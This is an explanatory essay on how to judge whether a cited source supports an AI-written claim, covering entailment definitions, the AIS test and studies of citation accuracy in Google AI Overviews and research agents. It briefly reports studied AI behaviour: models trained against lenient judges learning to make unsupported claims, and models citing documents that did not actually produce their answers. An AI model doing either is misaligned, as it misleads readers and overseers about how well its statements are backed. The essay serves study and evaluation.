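# What it means for a generated claim to be supported by a source

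## What is being asked when we ask whether a source supports a claim?

AI systems that answer questions now cite sources for much of what they write, with a link or a number that lets readers open the source and check it. When we ask whether a source supports a claim, we are asking about the relation between the two. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the source is the text, table or passage that the answer offers as backing.

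Most people meet the question in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes above the search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the first result that Google's 2.5 billion monthly users encounter. Such systems mostly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches pages and the model writes its answer with those pages in its input. "Deep research" agents do this over many rounds of searching and produce long reports with citations. A summary of a document raises the same question even without citations, because that document is the source for every sentence.

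Nobody can check that much text by hand, so developers use other AI systems to do it. A groundedness checker takes a claim and a source and returns a label such as "supported" or "not supported". Developers also use such verdicts to train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs are scored and the model shifts towards outputs that score well. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent whose reward is the score an automatic judge gives its finished reports. That judge applies general rubrics rather than testing only for support. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) makes the rewards for search agents "citation-aware". If a judge used in training accepts claims that their sources don't fully support, the model can learn to make such claims.

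### A bridge and eight claims

Suppose that the source is this invented passage:

> The Elm Street bridge reopened on Monday after being closed for 11 weeks. Inspectors had shut it when they found cracks in two of its six piers. A council spokesman claimed that the last repairs would be finished by June.

An AI system, with this passage as its only source, writes eight sentences.

1. *The bridge was closed for 11 weeks.* The wording is nearly that of the passage, so there is almost nothing to work out.
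2. *Inspectors found cracks in a third of the piers.* The reader has to turn two out of six into a third.
3. *Four piers had no cracks.* "Two of its six" suggests that the other four were sound, but no sentence in the passage describes them.
4. *Lorries were sent another way during the closure.* Almost anyone would guess this, and the passage contains nothing about lorries.
5. *Cars use the bridge.* This is so obvious that a writer would hardly bother to put it down.
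6. *The last repairs will be finished by June.* The spokesman has dropped out, and so has the word "claimed".
7. *The bridge, which carries 20,000 vehicles a day, was closed for 11 weeks.* The main statement is familiar, but the traffic figure tucked inside it is new.
8. *The bridge was close to collapse when it was shut.* The passage does have cracks and a closure in it, though nothing as strong as this.

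Careful readers can disagree about several of these, and they may do so without disagreeing about a single fact concerning the bridge.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Linguists and computer scientists say that a text entails a claim if the text cannot be true while the claim is false. The passage entails "The Elm Street bridge has reopened". It contradicts "The Elm Street bridge has never closed", because the two cannot both be true. "The Elm Street bridge dates from 1931" is neutral, because the passage neither entails nor contradicts it. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of sorting pairs of texts into these three groups, though researchers in that field have often used a looser definition of entailment, which requires only that a typical reader would infer that the claim is most likely true. Entailment also runs in one direction, so a detailed text can entail a vague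 claim that does not entail the details.

Many checkers return only two labels, so "not supported" covers both claims the source contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) separates the two. It broke each overview into small factual claims and compared every claim with the full text of every cited page. No cited page mentioned 6.98% of the claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.66%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.39%. Some of the claims counted as unmentioned may appear on cited pages of user-generated content, which the study did not crawl. If every such page backed its claim, the total for the three groups would fall from 11% to about 5%.

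A source that doesn't address a claim gives no evidence for or against it, whereas a contradiction means that either the claim or the source is wrong. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, gives a clear example of a contradiction. Asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's overview answered that no record of his induction existed, but it linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him as an inductee.

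### Support and truth

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a blog post that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Germain took first place, based on a South Dakota championship that never happened. A day later, according to the Miami Herald reprint, Google named Germain first among such journalists and cited the South Dakota win. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalled that getting this result took one article on a personal website with little traffic. The blog post supported Google's statement about the win, but the statement was false because the post was false.

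True claims can lack support too. The AI company Oumi, which builds a groundedness checker, ran the analysis behind the Times article. Webb (2026) gives the counts in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. Of 1,609 overviews, 1,472 contained the right answer, and 842 of those also contained at least one claim that the cited pages did not support. Oumi judged correctness only on the answer to the question but checked support for every claim in the overview, so an overview with a right answer and one unsupported side remark counts among the 842.

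Agnoli and colleagues measured support and accuracy separately in Google's overviews for health questions in September 2026. A checker compared the cited statements with the cited pages. After correcting for the checker's errors, the researchers estimate that 56.7% of the statements were supported (95% interval, 45% to 69%). One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction. A language model then graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The correlation between the share of supported statements and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

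The physicians' criteria mostly list what a good answer should contain, and 89% of the lost accuracy points came from missing content, but the checker assessed only statements that were present. Every sentence in an overview can be supported while the overview still leaves out a warning that a doctor would give. The study's design therefore cannot show that support has no bearing on truth. Finding out whether supported statements are more often true than unsupported ones would require grading the same statements for both support and truth.

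For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited experts from 32 fields to write questions and then assess AI answers claim by claim. The experts rated whether the accompanying evidence supported each claim and, separately, whether every word of the claim was correct. They also rated the claim's relevance to the question and the reliability of the website the evidence came from. The 2023 systems' scores have little bearing on current systems, but the distinctions between the ratings are still valid.

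A practical reason to separate support from truth is that support can be judged without outside evidence. A reader needs only the passage, the claim and an understanding of English to judge whether the passage supports "The bridge was closed for 11 weeks", but would need the council's records or someone who was there to judge whether the claim is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) therefore did not judge factuality in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They asked only whether a hearer would agree with a sentence of the form "According to [the source], [the claim]".

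### Source quality and relevance

The bridge passage supports the same claims whether it appears in an engineer's report or an anonymous post. The quality of the source affects how far a reader should believe a supported claim, so Rashkin and colleagues leave it to separate measures. Malaviya and colleagues describe a system that retrieved a blog comment as evidence for an answer about breast cancer. The experts judged the comment unreliable, which they could do whether or not it backed the claim.

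Quality is also hard to judge from a page, since a page can name its author and date and still give poor advice. Agnoli and colleagues scored the cited pages on two checklists for health websites, which cover matters such as named authors, dates, references and disclosure of funding. The overviews' scores on the physicians' criteria were barely correlated with their cited pages' scores on either checklist (0.10 for one and −0.05 for the other).

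A set of good citations can also mislead. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search Shapes Conclusions* that a research agent's early findings affect its later queries, which documents it chooses and when it stops. The documents it reads are therefore a selective sample. Every citation in the report may be correct while the conclusion rests on one side of the evidence, and checking sentences one at a time will not reveal this.

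Relevance is a weaker relation than support. All eight claims about the bridge are on the passage's topic, so all eight would pass a test of relevance. In a real case from the Miami Herald reprint, Google's overview said Bob Marley's home was converted into a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the three cited pages was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photographs from a visit. The page was about the right museum but didn't give an opening date.

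*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often cited pages are relevant to a claim and how often they support it. In the study, 14 models wrote research reports with web search, and a language model then judged each pair of claim and cited page. For the frontier models, between 81% and 96% of the citations led to a page on the topic of the claim, but only 39% to 77% led to a page that supported it. GPT-5.4 scored 93.7% on relevance and 47.7% on support. The researchers call the second score "Fact Check" and speak of factual accuracy, which can mislead readers because the score measures support, not truth. The judge compared each claim with the cited page and gave no credit if the page contradicted the claim, lacked it or left it uncertain, so a true claim with the wrong link fails.

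Instructions for judges sometimes conflate the two. A prompt for rating citations in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) defines a snippet as "relevant" when it supports some key points of the statement. By that definition, the citation for the sentence about 20,000 vehicles a day could pass even if the snippet supported only the 11 weeks.

### Whether the system used the source

A citation can also seem to report where the answer came from. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative attributions, which identify sources that support the output, from contributive attributions, which identify training material that strongly influenced the model to produce it. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same distinction to the documents in a model's input, separating the question of whether a document supports a statement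 from whether it caused the model to generate that statement.

The answers can differ because a language model retains a great deal from training. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital and has a document in its input containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may take the answer from that document and cite it. It may also produce "Berlin" from what it retained in training, then cite the document because it matches. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

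Their experiment tried to detect the process without looking inside the model. They had a model answer questions with citations, copied a few words from an answer into another document, and ran the question again to see whether the model would now cite that document. When they added the words to a document that the model had retrieved but not cited, it cited the altered document in 57% of cases. That figure comes from one model and counts only the runs in which the original statement reappeared.

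Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and included the runs that the earlier count had left out. In one run, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in its input. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the text with the planted words for between 9% and 15% of the cited sentences. On a fourth set, based on web text, the figure was 3%. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse.

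Khan and Bhuyan concede that once the words are in the plot summary, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that overlapping words can lead a model to cite a worse source, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Nobody can learn that from the claim and the source alone.

How much this matters depends on what the citation is for. A developer tracing an error needs the cause, and so does a lawyer checking which document a generated contract borrowed from. A reader checking whether there is good reason to accept the sentence about the bridge can use a passage that someone found afterwards.

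### "Grounded", "faithful" and "attributable"

Researchers rarely agree on a word for support. "Grounded" usually means supported, and the Miami Herald reprint calls an answer "ungrounded" when the linked websites do not completely support it. Rashkin and colleagues use "attributable" in the same sense, but "attribution" can also mean the search for influential training data. "Faithful" is the easiest of the three to misread. In work on summaries, a faithful sentence is one that the document supports, while in work on explaining models, a faithful explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Wallat and colleagues use "faithful" in the second sense and call support "correctness". The meaning of "hallucination" also varies. Webb applies it to any claim that the model's input does not support, so a true statement can be a hallucination.

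"Supported" can itself be defined more or less strictly. A prompt in *AttributionBench* (2024) requires direct and explicit support for each component of a claim and warns against reading too much into the source. A prompt in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) does not require explicit support and instead asks whether the document strongly implies the statement. Two checkers could each follow their instructions correctly and still return opposite labels for "Cars use the bridge".

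## Must the claim follow from the text?

Researchers argued about claims like "Cars use the bridge" long before AI systems cited sources. In 2005 PASCAL, a European research network, held the first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, a competition in which programs read pairs of short texts and decided whether a reader could infer the second from the first. The organisers needed a definition of entailment that human annotators could apply. They chose a loose one, and linguists objected within months. Anyone who writes instructions for a groundedness checker must also decide whether a claim has to follow from the source or whether it is enough for the source to make the claim very likely.

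### "Most likely true"

In *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) say that a text T entails a hypothesis H (the claim) when "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". They assume this reader understands the language and has ordinary background knowledge. They acknowledge the strict definition of entailment, on which the text cannot be true while the claim is false, but chose theirs for a practical reason. A program that answers questions has to recognise when a passage contains the answer, and people who use such programs expect very probable inferences to count.

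One item in the challenge paired a text about a May 1993 shootout at Guadalajara airport that killed Cardinal Juan Jesús Posadas Ocampo with the claim that he died in 1993. Dagan and colleagues concede that he could, in theory, have been wounded in 1993 and died in 1994, but they count the item as an entailment because the context suggests otherwise. They also accept that Yemen's national language is Arabic based on a text that only describes Yemen as an Arab state. Under the strict definition, both claims are neutral.

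An earlier version of this wording, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), requires that people be able to infer the claim's meaning from the text's meaning as they would typically interpret it. The 2006 paper introduced "most likely true", though the guidelines had instructed annotators from the start to accept very probable inferences. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a later round under the US standards institute, repeats the 2006 wording with one restriction: background knowledge may help a text to entail a claim, but it may not entail the claim by itself.

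### What a writer is committed to

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, welcomed the competition but thought it needed a clearer boundary. They proposed to draw it around author commitment, meaning what the writer of a text can be held to have put forward as true. They assume that the writer is honest and well informed, so they don't consider whether the text is true. On their account, a writer takes on commitments in three ways, and a reader may add a little shared world knowledge.

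**Entailment** is the least controversial form of support. If a text states that Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, the meanings of the words guarantee that he was in Baghdad that night.

**Presupposition**, which Zaenen and colleagues group under "conventional implicature", covers what a sentence takes for granted. Anyone who writes "Kerry realized that Bush was right" or "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" is committed to Bush having been right. Negating a sentence leaves its presuppositions in place but removes its ordinary entailments. If Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, he was there, but if he did not arrive then, we can no longer conclude that he was. Newspapers put a lot of background into presuppositions. A sentence reporting that Hanssen, "who sold FBI secrets to the Russians", could face the death penalty is mainly about the penalty, but its writer is also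 committed to Hanssen having sold the secrets. Grammar alone won't identify presuppositions, because "Kerry didn't show that Bush was right" has the same structure as the sentence with "didn't realize" but leaves open whether Bush was right.

**Conversational implicature** rests on the assumption that a cooperative writer gives as much information as they have. If Sue tells us that she has four children, we conclude that she doesn't have five. If a colleague writes "I had the time to read your paper", we conclude that the colleague read it. But the colleague could add "but I decided to go play tennis instead" without contradiction. Unlike an entailment, an implicature can be cancelled in this way. Zaenen and colleagues nevertheless accept common implicatures as legitimate inferences when a program is given only a sentence or two, unless the text cancels them. They exclude implicatures that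 depend on a particular situation. For example, an experienced reader can infer a great deal from a letter of recommendation that praises only the candidate's handwriting, but a program can't do the same without the information that the text is a letter of recommendation.

**Shared world knowledge** is harder to define. Nearly every text relies on knowledge of calendars, units of measurement and ordinary spatial geometry. Zaenen and colleagues also allow stable, widely known facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq. They see no point in excluding such knowledge and ask for a clearer definition of it, because the benchmark's labels were inconsistent about how much of it a reader could use.

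### Why matching words is not enough

The sentence "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John", because murder is a kind of killing. Negation reverses the direction. "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John", but the reverse doesn't hold, since Bill may have killed John by accident. A program that uses a dictionary to find that murder is a kind of killing therefore can't always replace "murder" with "kill".

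Linguists call this property monotonicity. A sentence is upward monotonic at a given position if it stays true when a broader term replaces the one there, and downward monotonic if it stays true when a narrower term does. "Bill murdered John" is upward monotonic at the verb, and its negation is downward monotonic there. The same sentence can be upward monotonic at one position and downward monotonic at another. If all companies have to file annual reports, then all Fortune 500 companies do, but it doesn't follow that all companies have to file them with the SEC, the US markets regulator. We can therefore safely narrow the subject, but not the rest of the sentence.

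Adding or dropping a word is therefore only sometimes safe. If the inspectors at Elm Street had found no cracks, a summary could correctly report "no deep cracks". Because they did find cracks, a summary that reports "deep cracks" goes beyond the source. Dropping an adjective can also change whether the source supports the claim. A summary can shorten "a clever spy" to "a spy", but it can't do the same with "an alleged spy", who may not be a spy.

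A program that counts shared words misses all this. One such program, mentioned in the workshop proceedings, was right on 56.8% of the items, when guessing would have scored 50%. Most systems in the competition scored between 50% and 60%, so few did much better than word counting. MacCartney and Manning later dealt with monotonicity directly. In *An extended model of natural logic*, they break the step from source to claim into small edits, predict how each edit changes the meaning of the word concerned, and then work out how the surrounding words, such as "not" or "all", affect that change.

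### Items that the linguists rejected

Zaenen and colleagues found that several examples from the challenge fit none of their categories, even though the challenge's annotators had marked them as entailments.

- A text stated that green cards were becoming more difficult to obtain, and the claim was that a green card "is now difficult to receive". Something can become more difficult and still be easy, if it was easy enough to begin with.
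- Hippos come into conflict with people quite often, according to another text, and the claim was that a hippopotamus attacks a human. An attack is one kind of conflict, so the inference runs from the broader term to the narrower one.
- South Korea's deputy foreign minister said that the country wouldn't change its plan to send 3,000 soldiers to Iraq. The claim had South Korea *continuing* to send troops, which implies that some had already gone.
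- One text had the White House failing to act on the threat from al Qaida before September 11, 2001, and the claim had it *ignoring* the threat. Neither description entails the other, though both entail that the White House did not act.

They also objected to an item that treated a statement attributed to al Qaida as fact.

Some of these pairs, including the White House item, came from annotators looking for sentences about the same event in different news stories. Two reporters can agree on what happened but describe it differently, so one description may not follow from the other. An AI system that rewrites its sources runs the same risk with every verb it changes. The claim that the Elm Street bridge was "close to collapse" resembles the hippo item, because cracks and a closure are compatible with a near-collapse, but the bridge could also have been closed as a precaution.

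### Manning's reply

Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied to the linguists in 2006. Manning argued that ordinary, untrained readers should set the standard, because applications need the inferences those readers make. *Robust Textual Inference*, a talk Manning gave that April, describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that requires.

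Manning's examples came from jobs that companies wanted software to do. In one, a customer complains that their Squeezebox, a music player, regularly skips during playback. A support system should conclude that the customer has set up the device and can hear music through it, and so shouldn't send them the installation guide. That conclusion requires more than the dictionary meaning of "skip". In another, a text describes Jorma Ollila joining Nokia in 1985, holding several management positions and "taking the helm" in 1992. Someone compiling a list of chief executives wants Ollila on it, although a person can take the helm without having that title. In a third, someone who searches for whether mobile phones affect male fertility wants the article about phones and sperm counts, even though it shares only the word "phones" with the query.

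A test restricted to what linguists can classify would leave out much of this work. In the 2005 proceedings, a team from Microsoft Research reported going through the test items by hand and finding that perfect use of grammar could settle only 37% of them, or 49% with the help of a thesaurus. There is also some evidence that people can apply the loose definition without any theory of inference. Three teams independently labelled some or all of the RTE data and agreed with the official labels on 91% to 96% of items, although the organisers had already removed the contested ones.

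Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied that circumscribing inferences does not mean excluding them. The test could keep inferences from world knowledge if people could tell them apart from inferences that the language itself licenses. This answers much of Manning's case, because the linguists could grant that the Squeezebox inference is useful and still want to know what it relies on. A bare "yes" doesn't show whether an item rests on the meaning of a word, an implicature or a reasonable guess, so a developer whose program fails on the item can't tell what the program lacks. A reader who sees the label "supported" beside an AI-written sentence has much the same problem.

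Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, later did much of this sorting for a small sample. They drew 150 items at random from those that annotators had marked as entailments in the third RTE challenge. Experts in logic or linguistics judged them again, three to an item, and noted any premise that the inference needed but the text lacked. After weighing these judgments, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis accepted 44 items as they stood, accepted another 64 on condition that a reader supplied any reasonable missing premise, and rejected 42.

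One of the 64 concerned Carl Smith, who fell into a coma after a skating accident and whose parents agreed on August 8 to let the hospital turn off his life support. The claim that Smith died on August 8 needs two more premises: that the hospital turned off the machine that day, and that he died as a result. One of the 42 claimed that a footballer named Wilkins left Milan in 1987. The source said that Milan allowed Wilkins to leave that year to join Paris Saint-Germain, but permission to leave doesn't guarantee that he left. The most common error, in 12 of the 42, was treating a reported statement as fact.

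These numbers probably reflect stricter judging than usual. The researchers recruited experts from their own contacts, told them to be especially wary of missing premises, and often sided with a single expert who raised a doubt. The study is better evidence of how many gaps a suspicious reader can find than of how often an ordinary reader would object.

### How SNLI and MultiNLI put the question

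Researchers who built later datasets followed Manning's view of who should judge. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) describes the two best-known datasets. One is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) of 2015, which Manning helped build. The other is its successor, MultiNLI, which contains 433,000 sentence pairs from many kinds of writing. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced it.

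Online workers wrote the claims for both SNLI and MultiNLI. For SNLI, each worker saw the caption of a photo but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers could use the original caption and general knowledge. The new captions became the examples of entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively. MultiNLI's instructions were nearly the same, except that they referred to the situation or event in a sentence instead of a photo. Other workers then checked the labels in the parts of the data reserved for testing, and a majority vote determined the final label.

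"Definitely true" is a higher bar than "most likely true", and claims that "might be true" get their own label, neutral. One SNLI caption reads "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". "A woman is on the phone" is an entailment, and "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral, as it would be under the strict definition. The right label for the claim that the cardinal died in 1993 is less clear, because the claim is more likely than "might be true" suggests but not quite definitely true.

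The workers were not looking for gaps, however, and some sentences labelled as entailments go beyond the text. In one MultiNLI example, the text states that tax records show Waters earned around $65,000 in 2000. The sentence "Waters' tax records show clearly that he earned a lovely $65k in 2000" is labelled as an entailment, although it drops "around" and adds "clearly" and "lovely", which nothing in the text supports. Zaenen and colleagues would surely have put it on their list.

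The meaning of contradiction changed as well. SNLI labels "A woman is sleeping" as contradicting the caption about the phone call. Two women could be doing those two things, so the label is right only if both sentences describe the same woman at the same moment, as the photo task encourages people to assume. In MultiNLI, the claim that Waters's tax records show he earned a blue ribbon last year counts as a contradiction, although a man could earn $65,000 in one year and a ribbon in another. The worker was asked to write something false about the situation, and even a silly sentence met that requirement. Writing claims to order also left clues in the wording that let programs guess many labels without using the source.

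### Claims 1, 3 and 4

*The bridge was closed for 11 weeks* passes under every definition. The passage mentions the closure in a phrase beginning with "after", and Zaenen and colleagues count most time clauses of this kind as presuppositions. If a correction said that the bridge did not reopen on Monday after being closed for 11 weeks, most readers would still assume it had been closed for that long.

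*Four piers had no cracks* fails the strict test, because inspectors can find cracks in two of six piers without having looked at the other four. It passes Dagan and colleagues' test, because a typical reader would infer it anyway. Zaenen and colleagues can also accept it as an implicature, because a writer who knew of cracks in more piers would have mentioned them. This assumes the writer knew the condition of all six. If the next sentence of the passage were "They have yet to examine the other four," readers would no longer draw the inference, and the passage would still be consistent.

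Adding a sentence to a text can never remove anything the text strictly entails. Looser relations lack that guarantee, as Korman, Mack and colleagues show in *Defining Textual Entailment* with a children's story in which the statement that a tree was happy is followed by "But not really." A checker that reads only a snippet may therefore accept an implicature that the full page cancels.

Zaenen and colleagues would reject *Lorries were sent another way during the closure*, while Dagan and colleagues would probably accept it. No word in the passage entails it, and the passage doesn't imply anything about lorries by not mentioning them. The reader would have to know what traffic the bridge normally carries, which is hardly common knowledge in the way that Baghdad being in Iraq is. But Dagan and colleagues require only that a typical reader would think the claim most likely true, and a typical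 reader may well think so here. NIST's restriction doesn't exclude it either, because nobody would infer a diversion without learning from the passage that the bridge had closed. Under SNLI's instructions it would probably be neutral, because it might be true.

### What each view costs

A strict checker would reject the claim about the four piers, which most readers would readily accept. A checker that applied strict entailment literally would reject even more. Korman and colleagues point out that "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country.

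A strict test also accepts some misleading claims. If 30 people died in a train accident, it is strictly true that 27 people died in it, but a reader will take 27 as the total. Korman and colleagues note that the guidelines for the fifth RTE challenge do not count this pair as an entailment. Similarly, the passage about Elm Street strictly entails "Inspectors found cracks in one pier", but a summary containing that sentence would mislead people. How a number is understood also depends on the purpose of reading. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis observe that a lawyer may read "Three representatives are needed" as allowing a fourth, while in casual conversation it usually means exactly three.

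A text that contradicts itself strictly entails every claim, because there is no circumstance in which the text is true and the claim false. A web page that gave two different dates for one event would therefore support anything. A list of mathematical axioms also entails theorems that take a hundred steps to prove, but reading the axioms wouldn't help someone check such a theorem. A usable strict test has to exclude both cases, and someone still has to decide which unstated premises to allow. Experts sometimes disagree about this. One text in Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis's sample described Philip Morris as the group that makes Marlboro, and the claim was that Philip Morris owns the brand. All three experts noticed the missing premise, that making a product implies owning the brand. Two answered yes if the premise holds, and the third answered no on the grounds that it doesn't.

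The loose definition handles Paris and the 27 deaths well, but "most likely" has no natural cut-off. Korman and colleagues give the example of a text which says that John entered a raffle with a million tickets. A reader would rightly think it most likely that John lost. But the text does not support the flat statement "John lost the raffle", because someone wins and nothing in the text suggests that it wasn't John. So a very high probability is not always enough, and the reader's confidence about the lorries is well below 999,999 in a million.

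The first RTE organisers never said how likely a claim had to be to count as entailed. They told annotators to avoid pairs whose probability wasn't clearly very high, and they discarded about a third of the pairs, mostly because two annotators had disagreed. A groundedness checker can't leave out borderline cases this way, because it has to label whatever the AI system wrote.

Korman and colleagues' own definition drops the probability. They propose that a text entails a claim if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the claim from what the text expresses. This resolves the raffle example, because a reader is justified in inferring that John probably lost but not that John lost. It also covers inferences that hardly any reader would think of, such as inferring from a text about Charles enjoying a relaxing bath that he doesn't have a morbid fear of bathing. For claims like the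 one about lorries, though, the definition mostly turns the disagreement into one about what counts as justified. Someone who knows that Elm Street is a main road into town may well be justified in the inference, while someone who suspects that the bridge has a weight limit is not.

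## Is "according to the source" the right test?

A test for support can avoid choosing between strict entailment and "most likely true" by relying on the familiar phrase "according to". Reporters, lawyers and students use the phrase often, and readers often notice when someone misuses it. Rashkin and colleagues based their test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), on this phrase. They posted the first version in December 2021 and published a revised one in *Computational Linguistics* in 2023. Researchers still use AIS, or automatic versions of it, to evaluate citations.

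### The definition

A claim can pass the "according to the source" test only if it makes sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, because nothing identifies "he". "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't either, because the time is missing. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is a stand-alone claim because it includes both the person and the time.

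AI systems often write sentences that depend on what came before. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot for Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot answers "he was 25 years old". Before judging this answer, a reader has to replace it with a paraphrase that makes sense without the conversation, such as "Harrison was 25 years old when his first solo album came out". Linguists call this paraphrase an explicature. It must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence was in its context.

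The next step is to fix the time at which the claim is made. Readers can understand "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" without its surrounding text, but whether a source supports it depends on when it is written. Harrison died in November 2001, so a biography with that date supports the sentence in 2021 but not in 2010. In the Elm Street example, "The bridge reopened on Monday" copies the passage almost word for word, but if an AI system writes it a month later, readers will think of a different Monday.

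The last step is to test whether the stand-alone claim, *s*, is attributable to the cited passages, *P*. It is attributable if a generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

In the Harrison example, *P* is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, but not his age at the release. The hearer subtracts 1943 from 1968, sees that Harrison's birthday came before November, and can affirm that, according to the paragraph, he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly allow this kind of arithmetic, so "Inspectors found cracks in a third of the piers" should pass too.

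Some sentences fail before anyone looks at the source. If the chatbot had answered the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", nobody could tell which band it meant, so there would be no explicature to test. Questions and commands fall outside AIS because they don't assert anything. A true statement also fails if the system provides no source for it.

### Hiding the source at first

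Rashkin and colleagues turned the definition into a two-stage rating task. Raters first saw the system's text and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and said whether they could understand all of the information. If they could, they then saw the source and said whether it fully supported all of that information.

The researchers hid the source because people tend to read cooperatively. Someone who reads the caption "Bradman scored 299" with the table in front of them can fill in the match without noticing that the caption omits it, while a reader who has only the caption can't. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial to making raters strict about such omissions.

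In the second stage, raters answered "no" if even one detail was unsupported. An answer that the New York subway opened in "late 1904" failed because the document gave only the year. Raters had to ignore whether the source was trustworthy and whether the answer was relevant. When a user asked in which era the British Invasion in music happened, one system replied with a list of bands, and the answer passed because the document listed the same bands.

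Raters judged each output as a whole. A source can support two sentences separately and still not support the impression they give together, for example if a summary puts events in the wrong order.

### What the annotators found

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad rated the outputs, with five of them judging each item. They were trained for the task but had no background in linguistics. The outputs came from two datasets of conversations, one of news summaries and one of table captions.

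The systems they rated are obsolete, but the scores are a useful check on the test. On QReCC, one of the conversation datasets, models trained on the task that could see the document passed about 87% of the time. Similar models that couldn't see it passed 22% to 25% of the time. On the news articles, a summariser that copied whole sentences scored 99.4%, and one that wrote its own scored 87.2%.

The annotators also rated the human-written texts that came with each dataset. The table's pass rates cover only texts the annotators could understand without the source. Alpha measures how much the annotators agreed on whether the source supported the text, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

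| Dataset | Source | Alpha among annotators | Human-written texts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Document passage | .76 | 87.8% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | One Wikipedia sentence | .79 | 15.6% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | News article | .69 | 54.1% |
| ToTTo | Table with its titles | .74 | 91.0% |

Agreement with experts was lower. Two of the researchers rated 50 items each from QReCC and CNN/Daily Mail and resolved their differences by discussion. The annotators' alpha against these expert ratings was .54 on QReCC and .61 on the news summaries. Most of the disagreements involved vague wording in the source or the output, which the experts tended to judge more harshly. Alpha was −.04, no better than chance, on the earlier question of whether a news summary made sense by itself. The samples were small, but the researchers apparently applied their own definition more strictly than the annotators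 they had trained.

The human-written text had low pass rates because its writers were not trying to stay within the source. The people who wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia replies were supposed to be engaging as well as informative, and they often added their own experiences. One, given a sentence about where Kentucky is, replied that their parents came from there. The CNN/Daily Mail summaries were originally highlights that journalists wrote to accompany their articles. The journalists could rely on a headline, a photo or what their readers already knew. One journalist wrote that the football club Blackpool was at the bottom of its division, which the article didn't mention. Rashkin and colleagues suspect that the writer expected sports readers to know the standings.

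The writers may have had their facts right. But developers had used such texts as model answers, and a system that learns to imitate them can also learn to add things that its source doesn't contain.

### AIS in 2025 and 2026

Even after practice, the annotators needed more than four minutes for each news summary, so researchers often give the job to a model. *CiteEval* (2025) describes the usual method, Auto-AIS, in which an NLI model decides whether a sentence can be inferred from all its cited sources together. Researchers call the resulting score citation recall, and they test each citation separately to calculate citation precision. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adapts both measures to study what happens to citations when a system compresses the retrieved text before answering.

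For one of its datasets, *GenerationPrograms* (2025) used an NLI model called TRUE, and switched to GPT-4o when documents were too long for TRUE. In both cases a model replaces the generic hearer, and the words "according to" may not affect the judgment. TRUE was trained on several NLI datasets, so it learned whatever their annotators meant by entailment. An Auto-AIS score from such a model therefore brings back the disagreement over whether entailment means "definitely true" or "most likely true", which "according to" seemed to avoid.

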